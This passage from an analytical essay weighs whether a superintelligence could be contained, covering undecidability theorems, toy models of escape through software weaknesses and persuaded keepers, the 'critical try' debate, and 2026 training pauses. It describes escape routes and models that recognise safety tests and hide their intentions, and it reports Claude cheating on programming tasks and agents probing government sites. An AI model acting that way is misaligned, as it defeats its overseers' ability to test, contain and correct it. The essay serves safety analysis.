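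He then considers self-modification, modelled as a fixed rule that turns each version of a system into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe version unsafe, and some further technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every version whether the next step will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he equates with narrow AI. This does not follow, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every self-modifying system, not one for systems designed with limits on what they can change. For example, a translation program could learn a new word every day but pass every output through the same verified filter, which no update can alter. One proof about the filter would cover all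 future versions of the program, even though its behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that whether a real system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

Another of his results is that, for any finite set of test inputs, some system behaves perfectly on those and badly on all others. This is true, and it matters if a system can recognise the tests. Pearson (2016), writing about the original preprint, raised the idea that tests might establish good behaviour with some degree of certainty. Alfonseca replied that he did not believe it would be feasible to make sure that a superintelligence never caused harm. This was an opinion about practice, which the theorem does not prove. The result about finite tests also does not apply to a checker that reads a system's code as well as watching its behaviour.

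*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) makes a broader claim, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But an unpredictable system can still stay within a limit, as a chess program stays within the rules of chess.

Pérez-Acle's paper, from November 2026, is the most careful about its own scope. In its model, an AI submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether to run each one. Every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For the rule "never perform the forbidden operation", a gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens. But no set of approval rules can clear every safe program, because a finite record can't always establish that a program will never perform the operation. For two other rules, never to reveal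 a secret and always to answer eventually, there is no complete method for confirming either violations or compliance.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A rulebook that makes no mistakes can never approve this program, so the program searches forever and does no harm. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program, so every reliable rulebook fails to approve some safe program of about its own size.

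Such cases are rare among ordinary programs and mostly arise when someone designs a program to defeat the checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test covering the first 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. A test covering 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length.

A superintelligence working against its limits could be such a designer, and here the theorems do bear on the argument. It could write programs whose safety nobody could establish, far more easily than a person could. But a gatekeeper that refuses everything it cannot clear would refuse those programs too, so the system would gain nothing from them unless the refusals became so disruptive that people began to run uncleared programs. The system would do better to look for a harmful action missing from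 the list of forbidden operations. Pérez-Acle warns that a forbidden operation is a specified event and "not a model of harm".

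## Whether greater intelligence would defeat any practical container

Undecidability does not settle premise 4, so the case for that premise rests on practical arguments about whether people could contain a very capable system. These arguments are that the system needs to find only one weakness, that people cannot foresee its moves or check its plans, and that it may be able to persuade them to let it out.

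### One weakness is enough

A system can escape its container by finding a single weakness, so the people guarding it have to close every one. Suppose a container has 100 weaknesses, and the system has a 1 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that it misses them all, and the container holds, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a better system, with a 5 per cent chance of finding each weakness, the chance falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, even though that system still misses 95 of the 100 weaknesses on average.

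A hundred weaknesses is a reasonable assumption. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of a kind that lets a program already on a computer gain access it should not have.

The result depends heavily on the other assumptions, though. The table gives the chance that the container holds, for three levels of skill at finding each weakness.

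| Container | 1% chance of finding each | 5% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent weaknesses | 37% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 100 weaknesses that the system finds all together or not at all | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 10 independent weaknesses left after repairs | 90% | 60% | 0.1% |
| Three nested containers, each with 100 independent weaknesses | 75% | 2% | Almost 0 |

In practice, weaknesses are often related. A programmer who makes a mistake in one place may have made it in nine others, and a system that spots the first will soon spot the rest. For a given chance of finding each weakness, this relation helps the keepers, because the system finds weaknesses in bunches and so more often finds none. But it also makes nesting containers less effective. If three containers run the same software, they share its flaws, so the second and third add very little protection.

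Repairs may help more than the table suggests, because people tend to fix the obvious weaknesses, and the system is less likely to find the obscure ones that remain. This holds only as long as the system searches in roughly the way people do. A superintelligence might easily find a weakness that no human engineer would notice.

As the system improves, its chance of finding any given weakness approaches 100 per cent, and the container then holds only if no weakness is left. If people remove each of the 100 weaknesses with 99 per cent reliability, there is a 37 per cent chance that none remains. With 99.9 per cent reliability the chance is 90 per cent, and the container would hold that often however intelligent the system was. Ordinary software falls far short of this standard. A much smaller container would make the task easier. If it started with only ten weaknesses, 99 per cent reliability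 would give the same 90 per cent chance.

AI can help with the repairs. In the Linux case, the models also drafted patches for the flaws they found. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) that a system able to find software flaws could probably fix them in little more time. If so, any AI capable of threatening a container could also help strengthen one.

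Defenders who use their own AI to look for weaknesses are still at a disadvantage, because the system needs to find only one that they have missed. Suppose ten weaknesses remain while people are using the system, and the defenders' AI searches at the same speed as the system does. The defenders reach each weakness first half the time, so they reach all ten first about once in 1,000 attempts. If their AI is ten times as fast, they succeed 39 per cent of the time, and if it is a hundred times as fast, 91 per cent. They would do better to finish most of the search before switching the system on, while it cannot search.

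People also have to trust the AI that does the searching. If it is as capable as the system in the container, they have much the same reasons to worry about it. If it is weaker, it will probably miss some of what the system can find.

The model leaves out alarms, which reverse the asymmetry because the keepers need to catch the system only once. If the system has to try 100 things to find a way out, and each try has a 2 per cent chance of alerting somebody, it has only a 13 per cent chance of going unnoticed. A more capable system would probably need fewer tries and attract less attention with each, so alarms work best against systems that are not much more capable than their keepers.

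### Moves that nobody foresees

The people containing a superintelligence might block every escape route they can think of and still expect it to escape, just as people playing Stockfish expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

But that expectation depends partly on the game. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, and the game is complicated enough that a much better player nearly always wins. Tic-tac-toe is so simple that a careful ten-year-old can draw with any opponent. Even in chess, a program with only its king cannot checkmate anyone. The people who build a container decide what the system starts with, so they can put it at a disadvantage.

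But the more useful the system is, the more complicated the game becomes. A system that only submits proofs to a small checker can surprise its keepers about as little as a tic-tac-toe player could. One that runs a company deals with thousands of people and programs, and its keepers could not list everything it might do, let alone prepare a response to each action. People also know only some of what a physical computer can do, whereas the rules of chess specify every possible move, so the real game may be more complicated than the one the keepers think they have set up.

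### Plans that nobody can check

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 changes to an electricity grid, and the engineers cannot work out the reasons for most of them. They can discard the plan, which keeps the container effective but means the system has been no use to them. If they carry it out on trust instead, the container no longer protects anyone, because people are doing outside it what the system could not do itself.

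Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, even when the answer is very long. Nobody could carefully read all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but software checked them. However, there is no exact standard for a good grid plan, as there is for a correct proof. The engineers could still ask for a simpler plan, run it in a simulation, try it in one town, or accept only changes they can undo. These precautions would catch most honest mistakes, but they are weaker against a plan that the system designed to go well in the trial and badly afterwards.

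By late 2026, AI performed better on tasks with easily verified answers than on open-ended ones, a gap that Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm". When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The gap gives people some protection for now, because AI systems are not yet very good at producing the kind of plan that nobody can check, but that protection would disappear if the gap closed.

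People can also use weaker AI systems that they trust to check stronger ones that they do not trust. However, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap widens. At one sizeable gap, estimated success rates ranged from 9 per cent in a simulated escape to 52 per cent in a debate.

### Keepers who can be persuaded

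Most containers include people, who are weaknesses too. If any one of ten keepers can release a system, and it has a 5 per cent chance of persuading each of them, the container holds only 60 per cent of the time. Requiring two keepers to agree raises this to 91 per cent.

That calculation assumes the keepers decide independently. An argument good enough to convince one careful engineer would probably convince some of the others, especially if they talk to each other, and the two-person rule would then help much less.

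The system might be able to persuade its keepers without lying. During an epidemic, it might offer to design a treatment if they connected it to a laboratory, and the offer might be genuine. A keeper who refused would be letting people die for the sake of a precaution. Organisations can prepare by deciding in advance what they will never allow, but they would then have to keep to that decision when refusing would do the most harm.

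### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the comparison behind all these arguments. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that power is what matters, defined as the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence does not determine who has it. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore describe modern people as already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

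Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a superintelligence should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, rather than with an unaided human guard. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They grant exceptions such as chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. They attribute these exceptions to speed, which they think is decisive in few real tasks. Where speed is decisive, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

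Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to losing control into two steps. AI systems first become capable enough to gain a lot of power, and then they use that power against people's interests. Those who fear superintelligence mostly see no hope of preventing the first step and rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first. Operators can audit a system before and during use, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs, make its actions reversible and give it only the access its task requires (the security principle of "least privilege"). They do not want a person to approve every action, because that would either lose the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve actions without properly checking them. They expect companies to adopt most of these controls for commercial reasons, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes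 to be worth using.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a system would have to earn its power gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it stole them, its operators would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system could avoid this by behaving well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that developers can examine the inside of a system they suspect.

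The advice about access is sound whatever one thinks of superintelligence. In the toy model, least privilege reduces the number of weaknesses, and a system with no contact with a bank cannot empty its accounts. The comparison with people who use AI is less convincing, because it depends on which AI they use. A chess player whose computer secretly picks moves that help the opponent is not as strong as the computer. The keepers gain only the abilities of the AI systems they can trust, so a system they cannot trust can still be far more capable than they are.

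Narayanan and Kapoor also do not claim that their controls would contain a superintelligence. They describe a world with advanced AI but no superintelligence, an idea they regard as incoherent in its usual form, and say they do not know what would come after that world. They exclude military AI from their analysis, and they call the prospect of keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box terrifying. Their main objection to premise 4 is therefore that the capability gap it assumes will not arise.

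### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made this claim partly testable. They expect that people already perform close to the best possible level at many tasks, because chance limits how well anyone can predict the outcomes. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest.

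In October 2025 the forecasting prediction still appeared to hold. ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters, uses an error score on which lower is better and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. The best model scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review that gives these figures, also casts doubt on several earlier papers that reported parity, because they tested models on events that had already happened and the models may have had access to information about the outcomes.

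The gap had largely closed by July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. However, the superforecasters had last answered test questions in 2024, and the comparison relied on statistical extrapolation from those answers.

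Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although teams do better. It adds that few of the questions resembled the unprecedented situations decision-makers ask about, and that AI systems might simply be copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

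In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench did better than copying the market price supplied with the question. Of the 527 forecasters in the test by August 2026, none reliably did, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median also fell short, though it and Cassi's system came close. On these questions, matching superforecasters may therefore mean little more than matching the market.

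Live tournaments avoid the problem of the old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in the summer of 2026. That lead is far too small to rule out luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot in the summer.

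In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he judges them close to that level, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. He explains that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it can analyse in detail what people have to judge by feel. If he is right, speed matters even in forecasting, where Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to have little advantage.

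Taken literally, their prediction has held so far, since none of these results shows AI meaningfully ahead of teams of trained people. But the bots went from well behind to roughly level in about a year. This is consistent with chance imposing a ceiling near the best human performance, and also with the bots being on their way past that performance. Tournaments over the next year or two should make it clearer which is true.

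The persuasion prediction is harder to test, because researchers can hardly ask people to do something that would seriously harm them. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one evaluation in which some people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others stood to lose something small, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity. Success at these tasks would not show that an AI could talk a guard into opening a container. The role-play by Engels and colleagues was closer to that situation. A model tried to win people's trust and escape from a fictional company, and more capable models did not escape noticeably more often. But the people were also fictional, and another model determined what happened to them, so the result is weak evidence about the prediction.

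Even if the prediction is right, it gives a container only limited protection, because keepers could release a system without acting against their own interest. They might believe that releasing it would make them rich or save lives, and some of them might be correct.

### Limits on any superintelligence

However large the capability gap became, a superintelligence would not be all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit:

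- Physics: nothing sends information faster than light, and a given amount of matter and energy can store and process only so much of it.
- Real time: experiments on living things, economies and societies take as long as they take, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them.
- Physical manipulation: some arrangements of matter are impossible, and making the others takes time and energy.
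- Ignorance: measurements are imprecise and knowledge is incomplete, which limits prediction and control.
- Complexity: some problems require an impractical amount of computation, at least in the worst case.
- Logic: some questions have no answer that an algorithm could find.

Several limits that apply even to a very intelligent system would help its guards contain it. A system that knows nothing about its guards cannot deduce much about them, and to learn how they react, it has to wait for them to react. A steel door is an obstacle to any system with no machinery to open it. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a computer trying 10¹⁸ a second would take more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

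Most of the limits are far above what an escape would require, though. Human prisoners have escaped without coming near any physical limit. A limit on one route also leaves other routes open, since a system that cannot guess an encryption key could still read one that an employee has written down. Genewein and colleagues themselves warn that the limits do not make it easy to tell whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Presumably they don't make it any easier to tell whether it could escape a particular container.

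People may also be wrong about where the limits are. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how much computation certain searches require, among the recent products of AI research. A container whose security depended on such an assumption could fail if the assumption were false.

### Whether people would withhold power

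In a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the lack of a single scale for intelligence does not make superintelligence incoherent. Size has no single scale either. People could argue about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, it may be unclear which of two gifted people is more intelligent, but Mozart was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

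The group agrees that chance limits performance at tasks such as forecasting, and that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most, but it sees no reason why that limit should be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. Superforecasters later outperformed them, and better methods of combining forecasts then outperformed individual superforecasters. People evolved on the savannah, where nothing selected for the most accurate possible forecasts. The results of 2026 are compatible with this argument but do not yet confirm it.

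The AI Futures Project accepts that controls such as monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find something better, but it expects them to fail later. It explains this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. Mickens says a good password is enough against everyone else, but nothing is enough against Mossad. An agency facing a hostile state has to worry about the loyalty of its staff as well as the security of its computers, and the AI Futures Project concludes that people facing a superintelligence would likewise need it to be aligned.

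The comparison with Mossad assumes part of what it is meant to show. Mossad is formidable partly because its staff are intelligent, but also because a state gives it money, equipment and legal protection. An equally intelligent person alone in a cell would be much less dangerous. The AI Futures Project therefore needs a separate argument that a superintelligence would get comparable resources. This objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power.

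Whether an AI stays contained depends partly on how much control people hand over to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations such as hospitals and courts to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. It also counts AI companies among the most important adopters. They are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and quick to put their newest models to work.

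A doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the decision, so the figure for doctors does not show that AI has gained much power in medicine. The point about AI companies is more serious. A company that uses a system to write its security software and design the next system has given it access to the container. To deny power to a superintelligence, every company that had one would have to avoid doing this, while its competitors gained from doing it.

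The two sides agree about much of what to do now. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor wrote with several others, recommends not giving AI autonomous control of critical systems and not letting it improve itself without monitoring. The two sides disagree about whether such measures would be enough if a system became far more capable than the people overseeing it.

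By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on conditions outside the container. With Rishi Bommasani, they announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a research organisation that would study how institutions can adapt to advanced AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly how close that is. They also want society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks, to become the central one.

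Kapoor and colleagues reject two views and take a position between them. One is that existing institutions are fixed and technology will fit around them. The other, which they call technological determinism, is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Many heads of AI companies hold this second view, as do some of those companies' harshest critics. Kapoor and colleagues think that determinists often ignore the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also think that neither side gives much thought to easing these bottlenecks.

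Such bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would transform medicine overnight, but a weaker reason to expect a container to hold. Some, such as the time a drug takes to work in the body, would slow any system. Others, such as waiting for a licence, exist because companies obey regulators, which an escaped system would not have to do.

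## Whether a failure could be corrected

A container's failure need not be permanent. If people could find and shut down every copy of an escaped system and repair the flaw that let it out, the escape would be an accident they could learn from. Premise 5 is that they could not do this with a superintelligence. If the premise is false, an imperfect container might be good enough, because people could improve it after each escape.

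### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known case for premise 5 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, so people can watch it fail and repair it. In the second, a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed, and nobody would be left to make repairs. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) rejects the argument but quotes its central passage, which concludes that ideas tested before the gap between the two periods "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

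The critical try is the first use of a system that could, if it failed, prevent people from correcting the failure. Engineers who build space probes face a similar problem, because they can test a probe's parts in a vacuum chamber but can't bring the probe back for repairs. Some probes work the first time anyway. An AI is harder to test than a probe because it may be able to tell whether it is in a test and may have reasons to behave differently when it is not.

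Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a colleague called Bob, whom people are considering as dictator of their country. Those people could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

In their view, slow progress would not remove the gap. They compare AI systems to dragons that people are trying to raise as servants. Whether the dragons mature in a day or a decade, they eventually become able to burn down the city, and what their owners learned from young dragons then has to hold for grown ones. Slow growth gives the owners more time to prepare, but all their experience still comes from dragons too young to burn down the city. It may also make the critical try harder to notice, since no single day would mark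 the change.

### The cost of ten attempts

Suppose people build ten systems in turn, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, independently of the others. If people can correct every failure, they should expect about one, which will do some damage and take time to fix. If they can correct none, they have to get through all ten without a failure, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent.

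| Systems whose failure would be permanent | Chance of avoiding a permanent failure |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Only the tenth | 90% |
| The last three | 73% |
| All ten | 35% |

If people keep building such systems, the critical try is therefore only the first of several. The first superintelligence might help to keep later ones safe, but only if it is aligned.

These figures leave out learning. Suppose that only a failure of the tenth system would be permanent, and that experience with each system cuts the risk from the next by a fifth. The tenth system's risk is then 1.3 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the lessons do not carry over to the tenth system, and its risk in that case is 50 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 16 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where the lessons do not carry over. Much of the dispute about premise 5 concerns how likely that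 case is.

### What people can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Eliezer Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. He argues that researchers can create small versions of alignment failures and test remedies. They can even study systems that deliberately appear better behaved than they are.

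Christiano also sees no reason to expect a drastic jump, because developers keep training AI as its ability gradually increases. He expects other systems to have either killed people in less spectacular ways or greatly advanced human research by the time one system could decisively overpower humanity.

Christiano's overall view is still not very comforting. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks the critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but has a much smaller effect on the science.

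Barnett and colleagues question whether there is a sharp line between the time before AI could take over and the time after. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, in which the systems could resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and people could observe and correct problems. If people genetically engineered each generation to be more intelligent than the last, they would likewise have many chances to notice trouble before the enhanced humans could defeat everyone else.

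This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI will go from harmless to unstoppable overnight. It is weaker if a system knows that it is somewhere between the two, because the system may realise that it would lose a conflict with people and so avoid any failure that they could observe.

Several AI safety researchers raised related objections in the comments on *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement. One pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A method that works in one situation may also work in a different one, so the argument has to identify differences that would make the method fail.

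Yudkowsky answered that many things would change at once. He imagined two dozen changes between the two periods. Twelve show up early in weaker systems, and researchers foresee and test for another six, which leaves six surprises. If a third of the researchers' solutions then fail, everyone dies. The numbers are only illustrative, and another commenter objected that two-thirds of the solutions working should be enough. Which of them is right depends on how many safeguards have to work. With three safeguards that each have an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises, people have a 30 per cent chance if safety requires all three, and a 96 per cent chance if any one is enough. The second figure is probably too high, because safeguards, like nested containers, often share weaknesses.

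The same discussion produced a better argument, about timing. AI systems might begin to plot against people long before they could win. People could then catch them plotting and test remedies while the systems were still weak. Or the systems might begin to plot only long after surpassing people. In the meantime, people would have very capable AI that was not plotting and could help. The critical try is most dangerous if AI systems begin to plot at about the time they become able to win, and the dragon analogy gives no reason to think that they would.

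However, premise 3 does give a reason to expect people to *see* the plotting only late. A system that stays within its limits until its chance of success is high enough will reveal itself at about the time it becomes able to win. But a system whose developers plan to replace it next month has little to gain from waiting, so it might try despite poor odds. Most such attempts would fail, and each would be a warning.

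### Help from human-level AI

*The Problem* argues that many alignment problems do not appear in weaker systems, which leaves little time to work on them before the critical try. Some commenters objected that this ignores a period, perhaps of several years, when AI is about as capable as people but not far beyond them. Everyone could then see how important AI had become, and researchers could study human-level systems for signs of bad intentions and use them to work on alignment and guard more capable systems. One commenter estimated that a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

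Contributors to *The Problem* doubted that the period would change the outcome much. One replied that the various ways people hope to use it seemed likely to fail together, so having several adds less safety than it appears to.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* explains how safe human-level AI might lead to safe superintelligence. Developers first train systems that reliably follow instructions on research tasks, then ask them to build slightly more capable successors that people can still trust. Those successors do the same. No system ever has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself, and the AI labour available for checking grows as the systems become more capable. In the essay's example, 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers work at ten times human speed. They would do 25,000 years of work in three months, although experiments that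 take a month would still take a month.

The first system need not be trustworthy in every situation. It might follow instructions only on research tasks that would take a human expert a year. Developers would ask it for a successor that is equally reliable on two-year tasks, and later for one that is also reliable outside research. The essay calls this a basin in which partial alignment leads to better alignment.

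Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered a version of this plan in their book. They argue that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that an AI able to solve it would be too intelligent to trust until someone had. The essay replies that many copies of a system trusted with one-year tasks might solve it together, without any copy surpassing human geniuses.

A commenter on the essay found a weak point in the first step. Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where software can check for some kinds of cheating. Nobody has a comparable check for whether alignment research is sound. A system that produced convincing but mistaken research would pass its mistakes on to its successors.

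So the plan depends on whether errors shrink or grow as one system hands over to the next. Suppose there are ten handovers and the first has a 1 per cent chance of going permanently wrong. If the risk halves with each handover, the chance of getting through all ten is 98 per cent. That chance falls to 90 per cent if the risk stays the same, and to 27 per cent if the risk grows by half each time. Small steps help, but they are not enough if each step is harder to check than the last.

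### Models that recognise tests

All of these replies assume that people can learn from how AI behaves before the critical try. In 2026 an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field argued in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that people are losing this ability because models increasingly understand their circumstances. Models can read the safety protocols and the code they run in, and will recognise a fake opportunity to misbehave. The researcher thinks models may already be as capable as they can get before good behaviour in tests stops being trustworthy evidence.

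A safety test could provide much weaker evidence if unsafe models can detect it. Suppose half of a group of models are safe. A safe model passes the test 99 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20 per cent of the time when it does not detect the test. If no model detects the test, a pass raises the probability that a model is safe from 50 to 83 per cent. If unsafe models detect it 90 per cent of the time, and then pass as often as safe ones do, a pass raises the probability only to 52 per cent. About 20 independent tests of this second kind would provide as much assurance as one that no model detected.

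OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a Canadian parliamentary committee about models that begin to remark, during a test, that the situation seems like a test, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. One researcher at a leading laboratory told Axios that they expect models more intelligent than people to be able to "trick us successfully", as reported in Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026).

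One objection is that a model would have to hide its intentions perfectly through years of tests and ordinary use, while still making mistakes at everything else. A model that mistook one test in a hundred for real use would almost certainly reveal them at least once in a thousand tests. However, a patient model could avoid this by treating every doubtful case as a test. It would lose little by waiting for an opportunity that nobody could have faked. Researchers can easily fake a security lapse, but not control of thousands of computers around the world, which a model could confirm by using them.

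Test recognition also undermines good results more than bad ones, because a model that misbehaves in a test it could have recognised has still revealed a problem. Bad results from future experiments may therefore teach people a lot about how models would behave without human constraints, so the personal statement goes too far in claiming that such experiments will teach them almost nothing new.

Researchers can also look for evidence that does not depend on behaviour. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models and reads their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. Fortune (2026) points out that this written reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. Internal activity may be harder to fake, but researchers would still have to assume that what they learned about interpreting it in weaker systems held for a superintelligence.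 Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection, because nobody could test that assumption before the critical try either.

### Whether the argument can be falsified

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object that if good behaviour in tests does not count against the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, it seems that nothing could. They do not demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence, but they call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable", and they compare the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

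Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting an AI of hidden motives to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but they argue that nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

In a point-by-point reply to the essay, a commenter who signs as S.K. argued that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model with bad intentions would gain nothing by acting on them now. Another reader argued that logical reasons to expect a danger remain valid even if nobody has observed it yet.

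These answers explain why harmless behaviour today is weak evidence of safety, but they do not make it evidence of danger. If a safe model and a patient, dangerous one would behave identically, watching a model should not change anyone's estimate of which kind it is. That estimate has to rest on what people had reason to believe beforehand. People dismiss the poisoned cookies because they know a lot about colleagues, including that few are murderers. They know far less about the motives of AI systems, and none of the systems they have observed could have won. That justifies serious uncertainty, but not the near-certainty of disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

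Parts of the argument are also testable now. If it is right, models will behave differently when they think nobody is watching, remedies will stop working as models improve, and capable models will fail in ways that weaker ones did not. Barnett and colleagues point out that models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them. That counts against the second prediction. The third had some support by July 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. The case for an unbridgeable gap would be much weaker if safety methods kept working through several large increases in capability, and if researchers who looked inside the models found no sign that their motives differed when nobody was watching.

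### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI corrected the failures it found in July. It noticed them while a limited number of its own staff were using the model. It then paused their access, turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

A larger correction followed in August, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It did so after a security incident involving its models and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to isolate its research systems more strongly and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

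In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that his company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

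These episodes support the view that people can learn from failures as AI improves. The companies saw something go wrong, or worried that it might, and changed their methods before continuing. They were able to do this because they still controlled the computers and no model could stop them.

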